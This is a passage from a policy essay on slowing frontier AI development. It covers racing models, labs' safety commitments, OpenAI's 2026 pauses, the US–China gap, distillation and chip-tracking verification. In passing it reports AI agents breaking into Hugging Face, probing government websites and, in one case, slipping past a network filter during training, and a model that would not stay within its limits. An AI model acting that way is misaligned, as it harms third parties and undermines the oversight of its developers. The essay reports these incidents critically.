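Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, which would move the world towards a stable moratorium. Most of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including open letters, opinion polls, the first global AI safety summit and the founding of national safety institutes. Since then, as Rendall and colleagues note, the Trump administration has promised to remove regulatory barriers in order to win. Roussel and colleagues' paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. These are reasons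 to be careful with its claim about where opinion is heading, though they don't affect its algebra.

### Developers that can watch and respond

In all of these models, the players choose once, but real companies can speed up or slow down when they see what others are doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

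A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a number that summarises the danger of racing.

| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not an all-out race |

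This is close to the pattern in the two-player example. The middle range is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so it is widest when each firm's progress does the most harm to the other. In that range, both firms could pace themselves but may end up racing because each expects the other to race.

In one of the paper's worked cases, the firms are in the middle range and one has a small lead. If its rival will race regardless, slowing down until the rival catches up yields 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, while racing at once yields 0.3448. The leader races for a gain of about 1.5%, although both firms would do better if they paced together. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits. If the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

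Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where firms can see the models their rivals have released but not the more advanced ones their rivals keep internal. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough, because a longer delay gives a firm that cheats more time to build a lead before its rival can respond.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge of rivals makes a disaster more likely. But their teams can't make or enforce an agreement, so they can use knowledge that a rival is close only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to cheating by racing, and knowing what a rival is doing makes that threat effective. Secrecy may therefore be safer in a race that nobody can stop, while openness is better if there is any prospect of agreement. Firms may also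 have less time to respond as a pause goes on, because growing stocks of compute let a secret advance reach the frozen frontier sooner (*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026)).

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much competition speeds companies up. In the model, three identical companies start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company always uses 5% of its compute for safety, chooses what share to use for capability research, and serves customers with the rest.

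Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a company that reaches a dangerous level of capability later is better prepared for it. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, the companies compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start over a rival multiplies a company's odds of beating it by 2.5.

Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe before a company will accept it. The risk is measured as cumulative hazard, *H*, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). If one rule binds all three companies, waiting only delays their profits by a month, so a fall of 0.0025 in *H* is enough. A company acting alone needs a fall of about 0.083, 33 times as much, because it loses ground to its rivals and counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, since the other two bear the rest.

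| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| One rule for all three, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule for all three, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The comparison between 18 and 69 months is less informative than it looks, because the 18 months is an input. Gan took that figure and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, whose figures are judgements. Gan then assumed that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of competition so that they would choose to do so. The 69 months is a result, but it depends on these inputs and on other assumptions, including that compute doubles every six months and that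 a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%.

Growth in compute is a large part of why the period isn't longer. After 69 months at that rate, the companies would have almost 3,000 times as much compute as they started with, so even 0.06% of it would be more than their original total. A treaty that also stopped the growth in chips would make the period much longer.

The result is sensitive to how dangerous racing is. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. If the whole period would take less than about 13 months at full speed, the companies would not choose to spend half their compute on research however strongly they compete, and the original calculation no longer works. Under most of these changes, companies that each look after their own profits still go faster than they would choose to go together, even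 though the common rule in the model maximises their combined profits and ignores the harm to everyone else.

Gan also considers what happens if one company cuts its research to the 0.06% of compute that the common rule would require and the other two are free to respond. The other two cut their research from 50% to 35% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

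The rivals slow down a little because the careful company has almost dropped out of the contest. Each rival's chance of winning the prize rises from one in three to about one in two, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and slightly less to gain from extra speed. By Gan's formulas, the fall in *H* that each rival requires in exchange for a month's delay drops from about 0.083 to about 0.075. It doesn't drop further because the two rivals are still competing with each other. If the prize were smaller compared with the rest of the companies' value, a small act of restraint by one company would make the others speed up instead.

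In Gan's model, if every company published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But any delay would bring back part of the contest, companies could keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read whatever the others published. Immediate publication is therefore a weak practical proposal, but the result shows that much of the racing in the model comes from the hope of getting ahead rather than impatience for the technology.

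### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' own policies contain the same reasoning. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy, to say that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

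Anthropic had gone further than most developers by pledging to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

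The two-player example predicts both changes for a developer that expects its rivals to race. The changes fit both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, because in both games the best response to a rival that races is to race. To tell which game the companies are in, someone would have to see what they do when they are confident that their rivals have stopped, and that has never happened. In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did, but nobody has been able to test whether it would.

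If each company's policy lets it relax its commitments when a rival does, one careless company can release all the others from theirs, even if they mean well. A better policy would also state what the company will do if its rivals hold back and how it will check that they have.

### What OpenAI's pauses show

OpenAI held back several times in 2026 without an agreement from its rivals to do the same. After discovering in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it began a two-week pause in the trial-and-error training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Six days later, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the model it had been most worried about.

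In late September OpenAI began another, larger pause. It stopped all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved tools, as well as ordinary use of those models with tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

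Days later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given.

Rivals kept releasing models. xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 9to5Mac reported. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially with restricted access. Google released more Gemini 4 models in October and November, while GPT-6.1 Astra remained unreleased.

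OpenAI's pauses don't disprove the models, because the company had reasons of its own to stop. Its agents had attacked another company, and a repeat could have brought lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers. In the two-player example, such harms fall only on the player that races, and as long as they are large enough, a player does better to pause even if the other keeps racing. A pause of this kind can be expected to end once the company believes it has fixed its own problem, even if the danger from the race as a whole is unchanged. OpenAI's August pause fits this description.

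We can learn less from the releases about how rivals respond to a pause. Companies take months to build a frontier model, so the ones released in August and September were well under way before OpenAI stopped. We would need to see how rivals divided their compute in the following months to know whether they sped up, slowed down or ignored the pause, and they don't publish that information. Gan's prediction that rivals would partly slow down is therefore untested. The prediction is also about a company that holds back for the whole period, not for a few weeks, which also limits what we can conclude from Anthropic's six-week delay in November.

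Developers also face financial pressure, which most of the models leave out. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for up to $517 billion of compute in the 11 months to August 2026, much of it committed years ahead. A company with such bills needs revenue from new models to pay them, so a year-long pause could threaten its survival, but a two-week pause would not. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that investors will not let the companies slow down, which is plausible for long pauses but too strong a claim for short ones.

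### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that these controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards.

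The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although it states that turning these steps into law may make sense. It also sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. Gan therefore expects the race to continue as fast as before, because each company still gains as much from getting ahead.

The audits could still make development safer. In Gan's model, raising the share of compute that every company puts into safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The companies put all of the remaining 75% into capability research, and the faster race offsets part of the safety benefit. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe falls to 4%.

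This is a reason to doubt that audits alone are enough, but it doesn't measure what the accord will do. Companies in Gan's model earn nothing from customers while they race, so they give up serving them too readily. The model also leaves out how well auditors do their work. An auditor who finds a serious problem might persuade a board to delay a model, as OpenAI's own tests led it to delay GPT-6.1 Astra. The accord's regular meetings might also help companies learn what their rivals are doing, which firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to know to pace themselves. But the accord doesn't require anyone to publish audit results, so a company that wants to slow down still can't be sure that the others have.

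## What outsiders do when the leaders slow down

Bessent's claim that China won't pause combines the claims that Chinese developers could keep up their present speed with no American models ahead of them to learn from, and that Beijing would want them to. The first matters more than it may seem, because if Chinese developers couldn't keep up that speed, they might never overtake American developers who slowed down, whatever Beijing wanted.

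### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. It compares release dates to measure how long Chinese models took to match American models' scores. Between 2023 and December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

The average is more reliable than any single comparison. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for instance, scored about 145 when it came out in September 2025, five months after OpenAI's o3 scored about 147. But Epoch's margin of error for Qwen3-Max runs from 140 to 153. A score of 140 would have put it behind an Anthropic model from seven months earlier, while 153 would have made it the best model in the world.

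Other general estimates are close to Epoch's. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields and found it about eight months behind. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also puts the gap at about eight months.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a shorter gap, but only for hacking. AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which only their developers control. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap seems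 to be narrowing. AISI warns against applying the result to other capabilities. It also doesn't know whether open models will repeat the jump that Anthropic and OpenAI made in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

All these estimates leave out models that companies haven't released. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, therefore adds two months to the American lead, which would make it about nine. The two months is the author's personal estimate, and the right figure has probably grown since OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic paused general releases. When American companies release less, Chinese models appear to catch up even if the real gap hasn't changed.

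In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Epoch, CAISI and AISI all measure the backward-looking gap, but a government deciding whether to slow down needs the forward-looking one. The two are equal only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did. If Chinese developers would be slower without American models to learn from, the forward-looking gap is longer than the measured seven months.

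### How a follower drafts

The best-known way for followers to build on a leader's work is distillation. A follower asks a stronger model millions of questions, records the answers and any reasoning it can see, and trains its own model to imitate them. This is cheap because the leader has already done the trial and error that produced good answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million such exchanges through over 24,000 accounts, as Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million from Chinese developers, including 151 million from Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. MiniMax and Alibaba mainly sought coding and long-task abilities, which are among the most useful for automating AI research.

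A follower can also copy methods, and often the most valuable information is that something works at all. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Within months, several other companies released similar models, some trained with several times less compute. Years earlier, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

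Waiting also makes data cheaper. Frontier companies pay a premium for new datasets and simulated training tasks, which the sellers later offer to others for much less. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, one of two identical companies waits a few months, pays a tenth as much for the same material, and gets the same training results.

Outsiders can also seek the leaders' researchers and secrets. Lohn (2026) describes Chinese efforts to tempt or coerce researchers into moving to China. He adds that Chinese developers would have studied the Anthropic code that leaked in spring 2026, including a routine meant to poison models that copy Anthropic's product. The most valuable secret to steal would be a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. IFP warns that AI companies can't currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing them.

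ChinaTalk counts access to American chips as drafting too, but that access depends on export controls, not on whether American models are ahead. A slowdown would leave followers with fewer new models to distil, fewer new methods to copy and a smaller supply of cheap data, but they would still have their chips and the models that already exist. A developer seven months behind would still have seven months of better models to learn from, so it would lose the benefit gradually as it caught up. Catching up with a leader that has slowed down should therefore be easier than overtaking it.

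### What 16 times the compute is worth

To estimate how much drafting helps, researchers need to know how far behind China would be without it. ChinaTalk relies on an estimate from IFP. The top American companies have access to about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP calculates from past growth in capability with compute that this gap should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation.

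A 16-fold compute advantage is four doublings, so if it gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds 13 / 4 = 3.25 months. A company with *R* times its rival's compute should lead by 3.25 × log₂ *R* months. Distillation is equivalent to two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The conversion assumes that every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, that both sides have equally good methods and use their compute in similar ways, and that the frontier advances at a steady rate. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, then a year of frontier progress, from more chips and better algorithms together, is equivalent to about 13 times the compute. If progress became twice as fast, the same advantage in chips would be worth half as many months.

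Other estimates imply a different lead per doubling of compute. In a separate paper, IFP puts the American compute advantage at only about 10 times and the lead at eight months, and cites an industry estimate that countering distillation would add another seven. The combined 15 months makes each doubling worth about 4.5 months. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes five times the compute and a lead of three to six months, partly because both countries divide their chips among many companies and other uses. At 3.25 months per doubling, a fivefold advantage should give a lead of about 7.5 months before accounting for any drafting.

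The estimate for distillation is the weakest part. IFP based it partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained small models on the outputs of its own R1 model. The experiments show that a weak model can learn a lot from a strong one, but DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning, while a rival trying to copy Claude can't see all of Claude's.

These estimates also aren't quite consistent. If the American advantage in compute is worth 13 months and the true lead is nine, counting unreleased models, drafting of every kind can explain only the four-month difference. Yet ChinaTalk suspects that drafting is worth more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only part of it. Either drafting is worth less than that, or the compute advantage is worth more than 13 months.

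### How long overtaking would take

If a leader is *L* months ahead and slows to a fraction *s* of full speed, a follower at full speed catches up in *L* / (1 − *s*) months. If the follower also slows, to a fraction *f* of full speed, catching up takes *L* / (*f* − *s*) months, and if *f* is no greater than *s*, the follower never catches up. The table uses the seven-month lead that Epoch reports.

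| Leader's speed | Follower keeps full speed | Follower falls to three quarters | Follower falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 7 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| One quarter | 9 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| Half | 14 months | 28 months | Never |
| Three quarters | 28 months | Never | Never |

People who warn that China will overtake the United States usually have the first column in mind. Even in that case, Americans who went at half speed would stay ahead for more than a year, or for 18 months if their lead is really nine months.

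ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting helps in guessing which column is realistic. Losing the chance to draft would not necessarily slow a follower permanently. China could still add chips and make its own discoveries, but it would have to regain the ground that drafting had covered for it. If the gap were 14 months, and Chinese developers then progressed at full speed while the Americans moved at half speed, the Chinese would need 14 / (1 − 0.5) = 28 months to get ahead through their own work. They would need the same time if they started seven months behind and moved at three-quarters speed.

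In practice they would probably be faster, because they would keep much of what they had already learned. Wildeford and Bearman argue in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that distillation gives a follower a better starting point for its later models too. If the Americans go at half speed and nothing else changes, 14 to 28 months seems a reasonable estimate.

Losing the benefit of following the leaders would not be enough to keep outsiders at half speed. Moonshot, which rents most of its training compute abroad, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. It would lose that access because of American restrictions on chips, not because of an American slowdown.

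### Compute limits and delayed releases

The leaders could slow down by using less compute for capability research. At 3.25 months per doubling, a company that cuts its compute once and then lets it grow at the usual rate falls back by these amounts:

| Compute given up | Delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 weeks |
| 50% | 3.25 months |
| 75% | 6.5 months |
| 92% | About 12 months |

ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. The arithmetic supports this, since halving compute sets the companies back by about three months, after which they continue as fast as before. That should worry anyone who wants a slowdown. Amodei wants an extra one to two years, and gaining even one would mean giving up more than nine tenths of the compute, or holding it fixed while everyone else's grows.

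By the same arithmetic, most safety rules seem likely to shorten the US lead only slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules under discussion would add 1–2% to the cost of training, reducing a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8 times and the US lead by about three days.

The leaders could also keep developing at full speed but release their models later. If American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would get their material for drafting about six months later. ChinaTalk therefore expects delayed releases to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. But delaying releases would not slow research inside the companies.

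They would also make the lead harder to see. China would seem to be catching up on public tests. Qian found officials who already think no lead is large enough, and this would give them a new reason to hurry. A lead that consists of unreleased models is also more vulnerable to theft, because a spy who copied the weights of the best American model would remove the whole lead at once.

A leader that halved its compute would lose about three months, but if it also released its models later, its followers might lose even more time.

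### What happened when distillation got harder

In autumn 2026, Chinese developers began to lose some of the benefits of following close behind American companies, even though those companies had not stopped advancing. OpenAI and Anthropic started hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this cut the data collected by distillers, who train their own models on other models' outputs, by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%.

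Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but missed the date. Someone familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly to blame. These safeguards have also slowed Moonshot. The American restrictions on chips rented abroad took effect only on 19 November, so they can't explain the initial delay, though they may push the release into 2027.

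This is some of the best evidence that drafting matters, but it comes from anonymous sources, covers a few months, and may apply more to some models than to others. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the safeguards to take effect sooner than the loss of compute, because they hinder the later training that improves existing models. Losing compute would do more to hinder the long initial training that a new flagship needs.

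Others think distillation matters less than people claim. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a blog post from June 2026, accepts that distillation gives a model an excellent start in learning to reason but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, thinks it helps followers catch up but finds the impact of the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February "very mixed". Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture. Both posts appeared before the autumn delays, which count against the strongest version of this view.

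Distillation may also survive the safeguards. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' exchanges as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved a lot by learning from the reconstructions. Hiding the reasoning is least effective for coding, because customers can still see which files the model edits and which tests it runs. A follower can run the tests itself to find out which copied solutions work.

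### How China could manage without American models

Chinese companies also invent new methods. DeepSeek surprised the industry in January 2025 with a model that competed with the best American ones and, according to the company, cost only $6 million to train. When GLM-5.5 was late, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let the model match others three or four times its size. DW quotes the view that American chip restrictions forced Chinese developers to become "more creative and efficient".

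Efficiency may keep companies with less compute close to the frontier for years, but it is less clear that it could take them into the lead. Epoch's Anson Ho sees little reason to expect them to discover better methods faster, since companies with more compute can run more experiments. American companies can also copy Chinese discoveries, particularly when the developers publish them.

Chinese-made chips are a more distant threat to the American lead. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will make only 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Most of China's compute therefore still comes from American chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. The founder of a Chinese research firm told AFP that US restrictions might be "an accelerator"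 for domestic chips (The Straits Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*). If so, the restrictions would slow China now but make it less dependent on American chips later.

Open-weight models give followers something else to learn from. Most Chinese companies publish their best models, partly because they lack the compute to serve many customers themselves, as Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* explained in 2025. When one company publishes an advance, the others can build on it. An American slowdown wouldn't stop this, but it might leave fewer advances to share, since American companies have published models too. In 2024, researchers warned the Chinese premier that the country's developers relied too much on Llama, an open model from Meta, according to Mendoza's *China is falling behind US in AI race, Chinese premier warned* (2024).

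All of the overtaking times above assume constant speeds, and recursive self-improvement could make them useless. If better models speed up research, a leader that doesn't slow down may pull away. But if the leader limits its use of AI in research and the follower doesn't, the follower could move faster than normal speed. At one and a half times normal speed, it would catch a leader moving at half speed in seven months, instead of the 14 it would take at normal speed. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American defence think tank CNAS, raises the related danger that abilities China copies now could give it a lasting advantage once they help it do research.

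This makes the timing of a slowdown important. If the United States slows to half speed before Chinese models can speed up research much, a seven-month lead may last more than a year, but it may last much less if the slowdown comes later. IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to use a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026. If no such model appears in the first months of 2027, the lead has probably grown.

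### What China said about the slowdown

Chinese officials were hostile to Amodei's September proposal. Two days after he published it, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", and Beijing said the calls for a slowdown came from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports similar reactions in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, predicted that "no company will actually slow down" because each only wants the others to. Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings an excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, said Americans always assume other countries will treat them the way Americans would treat those countries,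 but he also called for coordination between the major economies.

These comments show distrust, but we can't tell from them what China would do if the United States slowed down. Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation in the same essay, so Chinese readers had good reason to see it as an attempt to hold them back. China might respond differently to an offer that restrained both countries equally. Ma's remark suggests the Americans would first have to show that they had slowed down.

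There is similar suspicion in Chinese universities. A memo from Fudan University (2026) on the American campaign against distillation concludes that Washington wants access to frontier AI to serve American interests. From that point of view, a slowdown combined with stronger measures against distillation would look like the same policy under another name.

### What Beijing restrains already

China sometimes puts other goals ahead of faster AI progress. After the United States approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect the domestic chip industry. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) describes Chinese priorities that differ from American ones, including self-reliance in chips, lower costs and AI in physical machines. A government with these aims might not put all its resources into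 overtaking the Americans in general-purpose models, even if it had the chance.

China was also the first country to regulate generative AI, with rules on areas such as privacy and developers' responsibilities. It censors what chatbots tell the public and the data companies use to train them. The censorship slows developers somewhat, but its purpose is political control. A model could comply with every restriction on political content and still be dangerous in the ways that worry Amodei.

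How strictly Beijing applies its rules seems to depend on how confident its leaders feel. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), they favour growth when they think they are behind and reassert control when they feel strong. In 2024, when China was worried about falling behind, Premier Li Qiang promised developers "a more relaxed environment".

If the pattern holds, an American slowdown might make Beijing more confident and lead it to regulate more, which would slow Chinese developers too. Measures that make Beijing feel weaker could lead it to regulate less. But Singer and Sheehan warn that the pattern has become harder to interpret, because confidence in Chinese AI rose while the economy remained weak.

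Beijing might also have to decide what to do about a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos. *Kimi and Xi*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, discusses three options: let companies release such models freely, give only selected defenders access, or nationalise the industry. Xi spoke in favour of open source in July 2026, which fits the first option, but the piece leaves open whether he will stick to it. It also questions whether Beijing has any way to catch a dangerous model before a company publishes it.

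Nationalisation could speed up China's AI development. If four Chinese companies of equal size pooled their compute, the combined project would have four times as much as any one of them, or two doublings. At 3.25 months per doubling, that is worth 6.5 months, almost the whole of the present American lead. The United States could pool its companies' compute too, but would be unlikely to if it were trying to slow down.

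### Other countries and companies

No other country is likely to take the lead soon, but several could help someone else do so. Chinese companies rent American chips in Malaysia, Singapore and Norway, and the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand. Europe also has its own developers. In Epoch's data, a model that the French company Mistral released in May 2025 scored about as well as an Anthropic model from the previous October, although American companies had moved well ahead by May. IFP expects developers in more countries to reach advanced capabilities eventually as training gets cheaper.

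If one American company slows down alone, the most important outsiders are other American companies. They are closer behind than Chinese companies, have more compute, and depend less on the leader's advances. Claude Opus 4.5 matched GPT-5's score on Epoch's index less than four months after GPT-5 came out. A company with a four-month lead that slowed to half speed would stay ahead of a rival at full speed for only eight months.

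## Whether outsiders can be detected and denied the means

A slowdown by the leaders would hinder outsiders but not stop them. A coalition that wants to stop them has to find out what they are doing and deprive them of something they need. Anyone can copy algorithms and data in minutes and send them abroad. AI chips are expensive and hard to make, and large numbers of them use so much electricity that they are difficult to hide. Almost every plan for enforcing a pause therefore starts with chips.

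### The chip supply chain

An AI chip starts as a wafer of very pure silicon. A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on the wafer, and a chip factory etches them in, layer by layer. The factory makes the chips for a designer such as Nvidia, which sells them to companies that install them in data centres by the thousand.

Several of these steps depend on very few firms. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* names Shin-Etsu, Sumco and Siltronic as suppliers of wafers. The best AI chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which cost about $200 million each and are made only by ASML in the Netherlands. ASML gets its mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Smuggling one of these machines is unlikely because shipping it takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, as the Berkeley professors Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point out in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa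 en el desarrollo de la IA*.

China has probably come closest to building the whole chip supply chain at home. Fithian says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that China can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs foreign components. A handful of governments could therefore cut off the supply of new advanced chips, but they could do much less about the chips that companies already own.

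### What export controls have achieved

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022. The shortage of compute among Chinese developers suggests that the controls work, but buyers have found ways around them. Smugglers buy chips in third countries and ship them to China. Chinese companies rent chips in foreign data centres, sometimes legally. Some Chinese companies have had chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's.

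In November 2026, the United States tried to close all of these routes with a new rule, which former White House official Chris McGuire explains in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*. Exporters now need licences to send chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. McGuire says the first four had become some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. The rule also caps how much compute Chinese companies can rent.

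ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply two-fifths of China's AI compute, and according to Delo's *Afera Jensen Huang je le vrh ledene gore*, renting probably mattered more than smuggling. Losing that compute would set China back only about ten weeks, at the previous section's conversion of 3.25 months per doubling. The delay would be longer if the controls also kept China's stock of chips from growing.

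Because the rule doesn't apply inside the United States, Chinese companies might rent chips near Washington instead of in Malaysia. That might not be a disaster, since the owner of a rented chip can switch it off in an emergency, which nobody can do with a smuggled chip.

Export controls are an imperfect guide to how a treaty would work. China's government wants the chips that the United States is trying to withhold, but it would help catch smugglers under a treaty it had signed and meant to keep. On the other hand, a halt could fail because of one large leak, while export controls can leak quite a lot and still preserve an American lead.

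### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests starting with declarations. Each country would list its chips and their locations, and the others would compare the list with what factories have made and sold. Fithian adds that companies record chips carefully because they can deduct the cost from their taxes. Such records should expose a company that hides chips, but a government running a secret programme could falsify them. It could also leave out chips bought before the agreement or report working chips as broken.

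Inspectors can then visit the declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This requires permission but no new technology. However, it gives inspectors no information about undeclared data centres.

Servers around the world could also verify a chip's location by sending it signals and timing its replies. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but someone who extracted the key could reply from somewhere else. Existing chips would need an extra processor for these location checks.

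Satellites and electricity records are more useful for finding secret sites. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips need about 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. A site that size needs power lines and cooling equipment that a satellite can see. A cheat could build underground, or beside a factory that already uses a lot of power. It could also split the work among 20 sites of 5,000 chips, each needing only 7 megawatts.

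Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for hidden data centres. As methods for training across many sites improve, it becomes harder to judge what a data centre's owner can do from the centre's size.

### Checking what the chips do

Data centres will keep running existing models during a pause, so inspectors need to tell permitted work from forbidden training. In one method, compute accounting, the operator records what every chip does. Inspectors repeat a sample of the work to check the records, then work out whether the chip time the records don't explain would be enough for a banned training run.

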